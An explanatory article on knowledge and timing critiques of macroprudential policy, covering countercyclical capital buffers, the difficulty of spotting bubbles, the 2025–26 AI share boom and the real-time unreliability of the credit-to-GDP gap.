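# Knowledge and timing critiques of macroprudential policy

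## What macroprudential policy is and what its critics object to

Macroprudential policy is regulation that aims to keep the whole financial system stable, whereas microprudential regulation, the older and more familiar kind, aims to keep each firm sound. The officials in charge of macroprudential policy, who usually work in a central bank, try to make banks stronger while lending is booming so that the banks can keep lending when the boom ends. According to Baker's *Political Economy and the Paradoxes of Macroprudential Regulation* (2017), members of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree international standards for banks, first used the word "macroprudential" informally in 1979. For almost thirty years, it remained a specialists' word. Spain, India and South Korea had macroprudential tools before 2008, but Baker finds nothing close to them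 in the United States, Britain or the euro area as a whole. The financial crisis led the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, to ask regulators to build such tools.

Some of the sharpest critics of macroprudential policy share its goal but doubt that officials can recognise a boom while it lasts, respond early enough and put up with the unpopularity of curbing it.

### Why sound banks can make an unsound system

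Suppose many banks hold mortgage bonds and the price of those bonds falls. Every bank has lost money and looks riskier to its lenders. A careful manager sells some of the bonds to repay debt, and a microprudential supervisor, looking at that one bank, would approve. But the other banks are selling too. With few buyers, the price drops again, and each bank takes a second loss, which gives it a reason to sell more. Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues (2009), in *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation*, call it a fallacy of composition to assume, as the older approach did, that if each bank is safe, the system must be too.

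Microprudential rules can even make the selling worse, because banks that all follow the same rules hit the same limits at the same moment. The World Economic Forum's *Macro vs microeconomic policy* (2015) extends this point to margin calls, the demands for more collateral that lenders make when prices fall. A margin call is sensible for a single lender but can lead to another round of forced sales across the market.

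Andrew Crockett, who then ran the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Basel-based bank for central banks, had drawn the distinction nine years before the Geneva report by Brunnermeier and colleagues. *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett 2000) compares the financial system to a portfolio of securities. A macroprudential regulator cares how the whole portfolio performs, while a microprudential one gives equal and separate weight to every security in it. Crockett thought the microprudential ideal was too strict, because the occasional failure of one bank does little harm and keeps the others careful. He also thought it was not enough, because a single bank is right to tighten its lending standards in a recession, but if all banks do so, the recession deepens and their existing loans go bad.

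### Capital, the credit cycle and the tools

Regulators influence banks mainly through capital, the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses because the bank does not have to repay it. Capital consists largely of shareholders' money and retained profits. A bank that funds £100 of loans with £92 of deposits and other debt and £8 of capital can lose £8 before its creditors lose anything.

Some loans are riskier than others, so regulators usually compare a bank's capital with its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. The economist Jon Danielsson illustrates this with a bank that lends £100 to a hot-dog stand and £100 to Apple. Its total assets are £200. If the hot-dog stand has a risk weight of 300% and Apple a weight of zero, the bank's risk-weighted assets are £300, all from the loan to the hot-dog stand.

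The losses that threaten many banks at once tend to follow the credit cycle, the rise and fall of lending and asset prices over many years, usually longer than the business cycle. Frederic Mishkin, an American monetary economist, describes how the cycle reinforces itself in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *How Should Central Banks Respond to Asset-Price Bubbles?* (2011). Lending pushes up the price of assets such as houses. More expensive houses are better collateral, so banks lend more against them, which pushes prices up further. Lenders become less careful about who can repay, since they expect the rising price of the house to cover them. When prices fall, the process reverses. Crockett added that the usual indicators of risk are at their lowest near the peak, when prices are high and few borrowers are in trouble. He concluded that banks should build up their defences in the upswing, while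 they can afford to and before anyone feels the need.

One family of tools, borrower limits, caps the size of a loan relative to the property's value or the borrower's income. Under a cap of 80% of value, a household buying a £300,000 house can borrow at most £240,000. The BIS describes such caps as automatic stabilisers because banks want to make larger loans against each property in a boom, so the cap restricts more lending without anyone having to change it.

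Much of the argument over macroprudential policy concerns the countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that banks must build in good times and may use when the authority releases it. Under the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), a national authority sets the rate for loans made in its country, normally between zero and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. It can set a higher rate, but other countries need not apply the excess to their own banks. Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect at once. Officials start from a common published indicator of how far credit has risen above its trend, then use their judgement to set the rate. In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee makes this decision. It takes its remit from the government but decides independently (Broadbent, *Monetary and Macroprudential Policies*,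 2018).

Suppose a bank has £100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its other capital requirements add up to 10%, so it needs £10 billion of capital. The authority then announces a buffer of 1%. The bank has up to a year to raise another £1 billion, by keeping profits it would have paid out or by selling new shares, or to trim its lending so that it needs less capital. Suppose it raises the money and holds £11 billion when a recession causes it to lose £1 billion.

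If the authority leaves the buffer unchanged, the bank is now £1 billion short of capital. At a requirement of 11%, its remaining £10 billion supports only about £91 billion of risk-weighted assets, so without new capital it has to shed about £9 billion of loans and securities. Other banks make the same calculation, and the selling described above begins. If the authority cuts the buffer to zero, the requirement drops to 10% that day. The bank's £10 billion is then enough, so it doesn't have to sell anything.

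A bank can also let its capital fall below the buffer while the buffer is still in force. It then faces limits on dividends and other payouts, but not on its ordinary business, according to the BIS's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)*. But banks may be unwilling to be seen below a regulatory threshold in bad times, a concern the Basel Committee acknowledges. Explicitly releasing the buffer lowers that threshold. This is one reason some authorities keep a positive neutral rate, a buffer above zero even when risk looks normal.

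Authorities use this power. *Capital buffer announced* (2019) reports that Hong Kong's Monetary Authority lowered its capital buffer rate from 2.5% to 2% with immediate effect because the economy had deteriorated sharply since June 2019. This freed half a billion of capital for every 100 billion of risk-weighted assets in Hong Kong. Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that the British committee kept its rate at 2% in November 2026 while proposing to lower major banks' capital requirements in normal times by around half a percentage point.

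People disagree about how much to expect from the buffer. The Basel Committee says its main purpose is to ensure that banks have enough capital to keep lending through a slump. If the buffer also slows the boom by making credit more expensive, the Committee considers that a side benefit, and it warns authorities against using the buffer to manage the economic cycle or asset prices. Brunnermeier and colleagues had hoped for more. They wanted their version of the charge to moderate the cycle, though they did not expect it to abolish the cycle.

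### Lean or clean

Many of the objections are older than the buffer. Before 2008, economists were arguing over the related question of how a central bank should set interest rates when it suspects a bubble, meaning an asset price well above what the asset's future income justifies. Some wanted central banks to "lean against the wind" by raising rates before the bubble grew large. Others wanted them to wait and "clean up" by cutting rates after it burst.

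Alan Greenspan, chairman of the US Federal Reserve until 2006, was the best-known advocate of cleaning up after a bubble bursts. Mishkin's article for the Reserve Bank of Australia lays out the case. A central bank has no obvious reason to know better than the market that a price is wrong. A modest rise in interest rates will hardly deter buyers who expect enormous gains, and it affects the whole economy when perhaps only one kind of asset is overpriced. It may also turn a correction into a crash; supporters of this view cited the American tightening of 1928–29 and the Japanese one of 1989. The case rested on a belief that cleaning up would cost the economy fairly little. Wadhwani (2008), by contrast, argued that leaning against a bubble would improve economic performance even if it barely affected the bubble.

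The crisis ended the belief that the damage from a financial bust could be easily repaired. Mishkin cites research by Carmen and Vincent Reinhart which found that the median unemployment rate in advanced economies was 5 percentage points higher in the decade after severe financial crises. That is a strong reason to prevent such crises, but Broadbent, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, cites an estimate by his predecessor that suggests interest rates are a poor way to do so. Raising British rates by a full percentage point from 2005 would have left banks' balance sheets only 3% smaller by 2008 and reduced output by 3.5%.

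This is why tools made for the purpose are appealing. In the World Economic Forum's *Why we need more effective macroprudential policy*, the economist Barry Eichengreen recommends raising capital requirements when credit is booming and capping mortgages relative to property values. He would use interest rates only when nothing else is available.

Using macroprudential tools instead of interest rates answered some of Greenspan's objections better than others. The complaint about bluntness loses much of its force, because a mortgage cap does not affect a manufacturer's loan for new machinery. But an official who cannot tell a bubble from a justified rise in prices has the same problem when setting a capital buffer as when setting an interest rate. Mishkin answers that regulators should watch credit, which he thinks is much easier to interpret than asset prices. If he is wrong, the oldest objection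 to leaning against bubbles applies to macroprudential policy almost unchanged.

### The critique in four claims

Danielsson, Macrae and colleagues (2016), in *Why macropru can end up being procyclical*, list what officials have to manage if they adjust the rules over the cycle: they must identify the bubble, obtain a political mandate, cope with delays in measurement and response, and find the will to loosen after a crash. Failure could leave them tightening in the slump and making it worse. Joined to the long-running argument over rules and discretion, the critique becomes a chain of four claims:

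1. Officials do not know the state of the credit cycle at the time when they have to decide.
2. When they do know, they act too late.
3. When they know and still have time, they are unwilling to act.
4. If their judgement fails for any of these reasons, a fixed rule must do the work for them, and fixed rules are too crude.

Hardly anyone in the debate holds all four with equal conviction. Free-market economists make the knowledge critique in its purest form. A commentary on the Cato Institute's website argues that macroprudential thinking assumes "omniscient regulators" and ignores political pressure and the industry's influence. Some of the doubt also comes from the founders of macroprudential policy. Crockett told bank supervisors that economists are "simply not very good at forecasting the timing of peaks and troughs", and that policies meant to steady the economy can destabilize it.

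Supporters of macroprudential policy make the most forceful case that supervisors may be unwilling to use it. Brunnermeier and colleagues want capital requirements to rise in a boom, but they doubt that many supervisors would dare to raise them while prices are climbing and everyone is content. They therefore want rules fixed in advance. The Basel Committee takes nearly the opposite view. It says officials should not follow its own reference indicator mechanically, because the indicator does not work well in every country at all times. Both arguments are reasonable, and a critic who rejects the policy altogether can use the first against discretion and the second against fixed rules.

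Danielsson and colleagues object more narrowly to officials adjusting the rules as the cycle turns. They have little against rules that stay the same throughout, such as standing limits on mortgage lending.

Serious ignorance, delay or reluctance to act among officials would each be enough to discredit their judgement. To discredit the whole policy, a critic must also show that no workable rule could replace that judgement. A defender can therefore either show that officials know enough, early enough, and will act on it, or find a rule that works tolerably well without them.

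Each claim can also fail separately. A committee protected from politicians may be more willing to act than a ministry without being better informed. A committee that reads the boom correctly may still have to wait a year for an increase in the buffer to take effect, though it can release the buffer the same day it recognises a slump. The knowledge officials need also depends on their aim. To restrain a boom, they must recognise it while it is still growing. To ensure that the bank has the extra £1 billion when the boom ends, they need only require it early enough. Requiring it two years too soon still achieves that aim, though the bank must hold the extra capital for longer than necessary. Evidence that officials misjudge turning points therefore counts heavily against the hope of controlling the credit cycle, but much less against the Basel Committee's more modest aim of getting banks through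 it.

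## Can anyone recognise a bubble before it bursts?

Doubts about whether officials can read the credit cycle grew out of doubts about whether they can recognise asset price bubbles. To call a price a bubble, an official has to compare it with the asset's fundamental value, the price that its future income would justify. Sceptics argue that nobody can observe this value, and that officials know no more about it than investors do. In their view, an official who declares a bubble is guessing, and a regulator who tightens the rules in response restricts borrowers on the basis of that guess.

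### Why sceptics call it a guess

A textbook formula shows why fundamental value is hard to estimate. If an asset will pay income D next year, that income will grow at a rate g for ever, and investors want a return of r, the asset is worth D / (r − g). Suppose a share will pay £5 next year and investors want a return of 7% a year. If they expect the payment to grow by 2% a year, the share is worth £5 / (0.07 − 0.02), or £100. If they expect growth of 4.5%, it is worth £200. So a share price can double because investors raise their growth forecast by two and a half percentage points, and it may be decades before anyone knows whether they were right.

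Officials may sometimes know more than investors, because supervisors can read banks' loan books and investors cannot. But the fundamental value of many shares depends on questions such as how much a new technology will earn in twenty years, and supervisors can learn little about that from a loan book.

Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, defines a bubble more strictly, as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) quotes him as saying in 2016: "Statistically, people have not come up with ways of identifying bubbles." Under the ordinary definition, a price that is far too high can be a bubble even if nobody can predict its fall. Fama's definition excludes that case, but economists can at least test for the bubbles it describes, by checking what happened after steep price rises.

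Greenspan told a conference at Jackson Hole in 2002 that it was very difficult to identify a bubble for certain until it had burst. Ben Bernanke, who later succeeded him as chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued in 2002 that preventing the share boom of 1995–2000 would have "throttled a great deal of technological progress" (quoted in Frydman and Goldberg, *Financial Markets and the State*, 2009). Even an official who correctly identifies overpriced shares may therefore do harm by bringing their prices down.

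Frydman and Goldberg agree that nobody knows true values and that officials should not prick bubbles early, because price swings are how markets search for worthwhile investments. But they argue that beyond some point a swing is more likely to misdirect investment than to guide it, and that officials could then cautiously try to dampen it. Share prices have tended to return eventually to roughly their historical average relative to earnings, so officials may be able to recognise an extreme price without knowing what a share is worth.

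Posen (2011), in *Monetary Policy, Bubbles, and the Knowledge Problem*, offers evidence against acting on prices alone. Posen, then an outside member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, and two colleagues listed booms in 17 developed economies since the 1970s, defining a boom as a sustained period of unusually fast price growth. Of 50 booms in share prices, only 12 led to a bust within two years. Of 42 booms in property prices, 16 did. A second method, which looked for prices far above their trend, gave 13 out of 51 for shares and 11 out of 30 for property. A central bank that had acted against every share boom would have acted against about three that did not soon end in a bust for each one that did.

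The group also looked for early-warning indicators among interest rates, credit growth, investment and other statistics. Few caught more than half of the booms or busts. Posen concluded that officials could not pick out the dangerous booms in time, and he warned that the same was true of macroprudential officials who rely on their own discretion.

### Too high, riskier, or about to fall

An official who warns about a boom might mean that prices are too high, that a crash has become more likely, or that a crash is coming at a particular time. People on both sides of the debate tend to treat these as one claim, though the evidence for each is quite different.

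The economist Robert Shiller warned in December 1996 that American share prices were high. Fama often points out that prices then doubled. That is a fair criticism of using the warning to decide when to sell, but a weaker one of the view that shares were expensive. Frydman and Goldberg cite work by Shiller and John Campbell which found that when share prices were unusually high relative to past earnings, investors tended to lose money, after inflation, over the next ten years. An observer may therefore be able to recognise high prices, though a regulator might have to wait as long as ten years for confirmation.

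Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested whether a crash becomes more likely after a sharp rise in share prices. They searched American data from 1926 to 2014 for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. To avoid counting recoveries, they generally also required a gain of at least 50% over five years. They found 40 such run-ups and checked whether each was followed by a crash, which they defined as a fall of 40% or more from a peak within the next two years.

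Of the 40 run-ups, 21 (53%) ended in a crash, compared with a 14% chance of a crash for any industry in any two-year period. The crash rate rose with the size of the gain, from 20% after gains of 50% to 80% among the 15 industries that had gained 150% or more on both measures. This may explain much of the apparent conflict with Posen, whose method picks up milder booms that usually end without a crash. The comparison is rough, since Posen's group studied whole national markets and defined a bust differently.

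Fama was nonetheless right about average returns. The 21 industries that crashed lost an average of 42% over the two years after they were first flagged, while the other 19 gained an average of 46%. The average return across all 40 was about zero, much the same as the market's. An investor who sold every industry on the list would have avoided some large losses but missed some large gains. American health-care shares, for example, more than doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose by over 65% a year for another three years.

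The rule's timing was poor even when a crash followed. Prices peaked about half a year after it first identified the run-up, having risen by another 30% on average. Precious-metal shares in the late 1970s rose by another 107% after the rule flagged them. The timing of its signals also varied widely between countries in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. It flagged German technology shares in March 1998, 23 months before their peak, and Swiss ones at their peak.

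But a regulator doesn't need to make money from the warning. An investor who bets against a share a year too early may be ruined, whereas a capital buffer required a year early still absorbs losses when the crash comes. Greenwood, Shleifer and You's evidence suggests that it is possible to see a crash becoming more likely, but not to predict when it will happen.

They also found that share prices in the run-ups that crashed were more likely than in the rest to become volatile, to accelerate, and to rise most at younger firms. Companies in those run-ups were more likely to issue a lot of new shares. In the American data, growth in the industry's sales did not help distinguish the two groups, although it ought to indicate whether a boom has a real basis.

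The forty run-ups are a small sample, and fewer still are independent. Software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment count as four run-ups, although all four belonged to the dot-com boom. The study's statistics allow for this, and repeating the exercise abroad yielded 107 run-ups in 31 countries, of which 53 crashed. But crashes were more common abroad to begin with, at 24% of two-year periods, so a run-up roughly doubled the risk there, compared with almost quadrupling it in the United States. Many of the foreign run-ups also took place in the same worldwide booms as the American ones.

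### Booms that run on debt

A crash in share prices does not always cause a financial crisis. A speech on the Cato Institute's website, by an economist who opposes any attempt to control bubbles, contrasts two American busts. The Nasdaq share index fell by about 70% after the dot-com boom, but no banking crisis followed, because most shareholders had not borrowed to buy their shares. House prices later fell by much less but caused a crisis, because homeowners had borrowed heavily and highly indebted banks held their mortgages.

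Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor found the same pattern over a much longer period in *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), which covers about 140 years in 17 countries. They concluded that credit makes some bubbles more dangerous than others. Bubbles that came with a credit boom raised the risk of a financial crisis, and the recessions after them tended to be deeper and the recoveries slower. Housing bubbles financed by credit were especially harmful. But Jordà and his colleagues counted a surge in prices as a bubble only if prices later fell sharply, so their results don't show whether anyone could have recognised these bubbles beforehand.

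Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, start from what an observer could see before a crisis, using data on credit, share prices and house prices in 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. A country enters their "red zone" for business if, over the past three years, business debt has grown fast enough relative to GDP to rank in the top fifth of all cases in their data, and share prices have risen fast enough to rank in the top third. The red zone for households uses household debt and house prices in the same way.

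Credit growth on its own turned out to be a weak guide. The combination was much stronger:

| Situation in a given year | Chance that a crisis begins within three years |
|---|---|
| Neither credit nor asset prices growing fast | about 7% |
| Household red zone | 37% |
| Business red zone | 45% |
| Both red zones at once | 79% |

The last figure comes from only 19 cases. The evidence for the others is also weaker than it looks, because each year counts separately. Denmark was in the business red zone in 2005, 2006 and 2007 and had a crisis in 2008, which counts as three successful warnings of one crisis.

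Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view of the officials who managed the American crisis. Timothy Geithner, a former US Treasury secretary, wrote that financial crises "cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted". The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006. After also accounting for how many other countries were overheating, the estimated chance of an American crisis within three years was 31% in 2002 and 51% in 2006. The pattern also appears in data from before 2008 alone, so hindsight about that crisis does not explain it.

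Nobody could have used the red zone to tell when a crisis would start, because the chance of one in the first year was only 13 or 14%. Only 64% of crises followed a red-zone warning of either kind in the previous three years. More than half of the warnings in the business red zone were false alarms, and whether the warnings are worth acting on depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

### Can a regulator watch fragility instead?

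Defenders of macroprudential policy reply that regulators should assess the financial system's fragility, meaning how badly it would suffer if prices fell, and can leave the fundamental value of shares and houses to the market. A bank with too little capital will fail after a large loss, whether or not the loss came from a bubble bursting. Officials can measure current capital and debt without forecasting how well a new technology will do. Mishkin's advice to watch credit is a version of this reply.

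Sceptics answer that fragility is not easy to separate from value, because a supervisor cannot know how fragile a bank is without some idea of how far prices could fall. Suppose a bank has lent £240,000 against a house worth £300,000. The loan looks safe, with £60,000 to spare. But if the house was overpriced and its value falls by 30%, to £210,000, it is worth £30,000 less than the loan. Crockett's warning that risk looks lowest near the peak applies to such loans.

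Supervisors can have the relevant data and still misread it. Frydman and Goldberg point to evidence that information about financial institutions' holdings was widely available before 2008, and supervisors still missed the danger. They blame standard risk measures, which relied on recent price fluctuations and ignored the tendency of prices to swing far from their usual levels and back.

The red zone partly answers the objection about value, because officials can see that prices and debt have both risen unusually fast without deciding what a house is worth. In 2011, Posen wrote that policymakers would need more than price movements to tell which booms to stop, and the red zone provides some of that additional information. His group's indicators had performed badly, but they were meant to predict booms and busts in asset prices, and banking crises may be easier to foresee. Posen noted that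 similar indicators had worked much better for financial crises in emerging economies.

The speaker in the Cato Institute's text argues instead that if the danger lies in banks that borrow too much, they should have to hold more capital at all times and value their assets at market prices. He would also end the tax deduction for interest, which encourages borrowing. None of these measures requires anyone to recognise a boom. This is a strong argument against making policy depend on spotting bubbles, but he also concedes much of what macroprudential regulators want, which is a banking system that can survive when a bubble bursts.

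### The AI share boom as a live test

Since 2025, the rise in AI-related shares has given both sides a case to follow in real time. There have been many warnings. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Bank of England on AI mania*, recounts that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, set off a fall in technology shares that August by using the word "bubble". Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, soon spoke in similar terms.

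The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025) records the committee's judgment that share prices looked "stretched" on a number of measures and that the risk of a sharp correction had increased, but the committee did not say when a correction would come. Reuters' *Markets face 'sharp correction' if mood sours on AI or Fed freedom* (2025) reported that, on some measures, American shares were about as expensive as they had been near the peak of the dot-com boom.

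Prices and borrowing kept rising for much of the following year. Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*, reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, again warned of shocks from AI in October 2026, when AI-related debt issuance for the year had reached about $450 billion. On 3 November, the committee said the chance of several linked shocks had risen but left its capital buffer at 2%, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026).

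Shares in AI companies fell sharply that autumn. Even after the falls, the Bank of England thought share prices looked stretched on some measures, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026).

A defender can point out that the Bank gave its warning a year before the falls, and a sceptic can answer that a warning with no date attached was likely to look right sooner or later, but neither point settles much. Greenwood, Shleifer and You count a fall as a crash only if it reaches 40% within two years, and that period runs to October 2027 for the Bank's warning. Even then, one case could not decide the matter, because neither a crash nor a soft landing would be surprising if the chance of a crash was about one in two.

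The fundamental value of these companies also remains as uncertain as the sceptics say. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026) reports that Bailey, speaking in Zurich on 9 November, warned that investors might be paying for gains that would come late or never, but also credited investment in AI with helping the British economy. Bernanke's worry about holding back a useful technology applies here too.

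The change in how companies pay for the AI boom may matter more for financial stability than the level of share prices. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud-computing companies would issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The boom is becoming less like the dot-com boom, in which shareholders bore most of the losses.

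AI borrowing does not necessarily mean that a crisis is near, and it would not by itself put the United States in the business red zone. To reach that zone, a country's business debt has to grow by about nine percentage points of GDP in three years. American GDP is a little over $30 trillion, so $450 billion of AI debt a year would add about four and a half points over three years, even if American companies had issued all of it and repaid none. Other borrowing could make up the difference.

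National totals also don't always show who would bear the losses. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Central Bank judged the euro area's banks well placed to absorb shocks. The ECB considered some other financial firms more vulnerable, and protections against system-wide risk less developed for them. The countercyclical capital buffer applies to banks, so raising it would do little to strengthen these firms directly.

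## Measuring the credit cycle in real time

Mishkin's advice to watch credit rather than asset prices helps only if officials can tell how much credit is too much. Many start from the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's ratio of credit to GDP and that ratio's estimated long-run trend. Because the Basel Committee has published the method, critics can calculate the gap for any past date using only the data available then, and compare it with the gap calculated for the same date from today's data.

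### From credit to a capital buffer

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out the calculation in three steps. The first is to divide credit by GDP. Credit here means all debt owed by households and non-financial businesses to any lender, since banks can suffer from a lending boom driven by other lenders. It excludes government debt, which tends to fall in good times and would hide part of the boom. A country with £3 trillion of private debt and a GDP of £2 trillion has a ratio of 150%.

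In many countries this ratio has drifted upwards for decades as more people and firms gained access to loans, so a high ratio isn't alarming in itself. The second step is therefore to estimate its trend with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard tool for drawing a smooth line through an uneven series. The filter picks the line that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ (ratio − trend)² + λ × Σ (change in the trend's slope)²

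The first part grows when the line strays from the data, and the second grows when the line bends. The smoothing parameter, λ, sets how much weight bending gets. Economists who study business cycles with quarterly data use 1,600. The Committee chose 400,000, which suits a credit cycle about four times as long as the business cycle (1,600 times four to the fourth power is roughly 400,000). At that setting, changing the slope by a hundredth of a percentage point in one quarter adds as much to the total as missing the ratio by about six percentage points, so the resulting trend is almost a straight line.

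Officials don't have future data, so they use a one-sided version of the filter. Each quarter they fit the trend line to the data available so far and take its last point as that quarter's trend. The gap is the ratio minus this trend.

The third step turns the gap into a suggested buffer. The guide is zero when the gap is 2 percentage points or less and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets when it is 10 or more. In between, it rises in a straight line:

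buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 points therefore gives a buffer of 1.25%.

The Committee chose the credit-to-GDP gap after economists at the BIS had compared it with many other indicators. Property and share prices also rose above trend before crises, but they fell back long before banks got into trouble, so a buffer tied to them would have been released too soon. Bank losses were low in mild and extreme booms alike, so a buffer tied to them would have been very large early in every expansion. The gap tended to rise smoothly, and well above zero, before the most serious crises. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011) likewise found in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* that the gap was the best of the variables they tested for deciding when to build up the buffer.

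### How a gap of 6 becomes a gap of 1

Suppose the ratio is 150% and the filter estimates the trend at 144%. The gap is 6 percentage points, so the authority follows the guide and announces a buffer of 1.25%. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets then needs another £1.25 billion of capital.

Credit then keeps growing for five years. When an economist runs the filter over the longer series, the line passes through 149% in the quarter of the decision. That makes the gap only 1 point, so the guide would have been zero. The line moved because the later data made the rise in credit look normal, not because the figures for credit or GDP were corrected. At the end of a series, the filter cannot separate a new trend in credit from a boom that will fade.

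Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, measured how much estimates of the US credit-to-GDP gap were later revised. The two Federal Reserve economists used 63 successive editions of the data, from 1995 to 2010. They calculated the gap at each date from the figures available at the time, from the latest figures up to that date, and from the full set of latest figures. The first two estimates differed from the third by similar amounts, so corrections to the data explained little of the revision. Most of it arose because the estimated trend is unstable at the end of the sample.

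Over the whole period from 1980 to 2010, with λ at 400,000, they found that the typical revision was about three-quarters as large as the typical gap. The real-time gap was too high by 2.6 points on average, and allowing for this bias raised the figure to 84%. The largest downward revision was 10 points, which could take the suggested buffer from its maximum to zero. In 27% of quarters the gap later changed sign, so credit that had looked excessive now looked scarce, or the reverse.

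To see how this would have affected decisions, Edge and Meisenzahl counted a gap in the top tenth of its historical range as an alarm. Only 40% of the real-time alarms still looked justified later, but 91% of the quarters that later looked excessive had set off an alarm at the time. The American gap seldom missed excess credit but often indicated it where later estimates showed none. Smaller values of λ did worse on every count:

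| Smoothing parameter | Size of revision relative to gap | Sign later changed | Real-time alarms later confirmed | Later alarms caught in real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 119% | 38% | 15% | 33% |
| 25,000 | 112% | 40% | 19% | 39% |
| 125,000 | 91% | 31% | 33% | 70% |
| 400,000 | 74% | 27% | 40% | 91% |

Banks get a year to build the buffer, but that would not have given officials much chance to notice a mistake, because most of the revision to the credit-to-GDP gap came later. With a smoothing parameter of 400,000, revisions within the first year were only about a quarter as large as the eventual ones.

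Edge and Meisenzahl estimated the cost of such a mistake at two dates, the last quarter of 2001 and the second quarter of 2003, when several versions of the gap produced a warning that later estimates did not support. They added a buffer of 2 percentage points to the 10% capital ratio that American banks needed to count as well capitalised, and calculated how far each bank would have fallen short. The shortfalls totalled $24.4 billion in 2001.

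The estimates of lost lending rely on earlier research. The low estimate assumes that banks lend $1.86 less for each dollar of capital they are missing, which reduces lending by $45 billion. The high estimate assumes that they lend $3.16 less for each dollar the regulator demands and also cut lending to build a further safety margin of one percentage point, for a total reduction of $141 billion. For 2003, the estimated reduction ranged from $53 billion to $162 billion. A buffer of only half a percentage point in 2001 might have reduced lending by as little as $4 billion.

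The high figure for 2001 would have turned a flat year for bank lending into a contraction like those that followed the recessions of 1990–91 and 2007–09, just as the economy was starting to recover. Interest rates would hardly have moved, since the studies that Edge and Meisenzahl cite suggest that even ten extra percentage points of capital add at most about a third of a percentage point to the cost of a loan. Edge and Meisenzahl did not estimate the buffer's benefit in a crisis.

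### Does a revision make the alarm wrong?

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The Credit-to-GDP gap and Countercyclical Capital Buffers*, accept that many of the criticisms are factually accurate but argue that critics misunderstand the gap's purpose. The gap is a common starting point for decisions about protecting banks, so it should be judged by whether it rises before banking crises. They conclude that it has been a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. A real-time gap can predict crises well even if it predicts its own later value poorly.

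In *The credit-to-GDP gap and complementary indicators for macroprudential policy*, Giese, Andersen and colleagues identify three periods in about fifty years when British banks got into serious trouble: 1973–75, 1990–94 and from 2007. The credit-to-GDP gap would have signalled the need for a capital buffer before all three. In Britain too, the gap calculated in real time differs greatly from the gap calculated with hindsight, but the real-time gap gave the earlier warning in the booms of the late 1980s and the mid-2000s. The real-time trend uses only data available at the time and lags behind actual credit, so fast-growing credit rises above it sooner.

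Giese and colleagues also checked whether statistics that were later revised would have misled officials. British statisticians revised the credit-to-GDP ratio substantially for the years after 2004, but an error in one quarter tended to persist into the next, so the trend moved along with the ratio and the gap changed less. This may not hold everywhere. VoxEU's *The BIS credit-to-GDP gap and its critiques* warns that GDP revisions, which Switzerland makes regularly, can considerably affect the gap. Three British episodes are also a small sample, and Giese and colleagues caution that the gap's past success does not guarantee it will work next time.

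The American false alarms look more like correct warnings if the test is whether a crisis followed. The two dates that Edge and Meisenzahl chose fall early in a long rise in debt that ended in the crisis of 2007–09, and the United States entered Greenwood and colleagues' household red zone in 2002. One reason the later estimates show no excess in those years is that credit kept growing, which raised the filter's estimate of the trend. This effect is larger the longer a boom lasts. Banks that built a buffer in 2003 and kept it would have entered the crisis with more capital.

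Even so, the warning signals came four to six years before the crisis, the first at the bottom of a recession. Officials would have had to defend the buffer for all that time without any visible benefit.

### The argument over the filter

In *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (2018), the econometrician James Hamilton went further than Edge and Meisenzahl. He argued that the filter can produce cycles that are not in the data. It also treats the end of a series differently from the middle, which is the source of the American revisions, and the way economists normally use it conflicts with the statistical theory behind it. Hamilton's alternative is to forecast the ratio from its values about five years earlier and treat the forecast error as the gap.

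Drehmann and Yetman (2021), in *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?*, agree with these criticisms. But they point out that no theory defines excessive credit, so every gap is only an indicator, and officials should use whichever one predicts crises best. They compared several on data for 41 economies from 1970 to 2017. Hamilton's method did poorly when they estimated it separately for each country, because in a long boom the equation starts to forecast fast credit growth, which hides the excess. When they pooled all the countries, it beat the official gap by only one more correct quarter in ten years. The plain five-year change in the ratio performed about as well. Whichever measure they used, about 30% of the signals were wrong, so officials who followed one mechanically could expect it to mislead them about that often.

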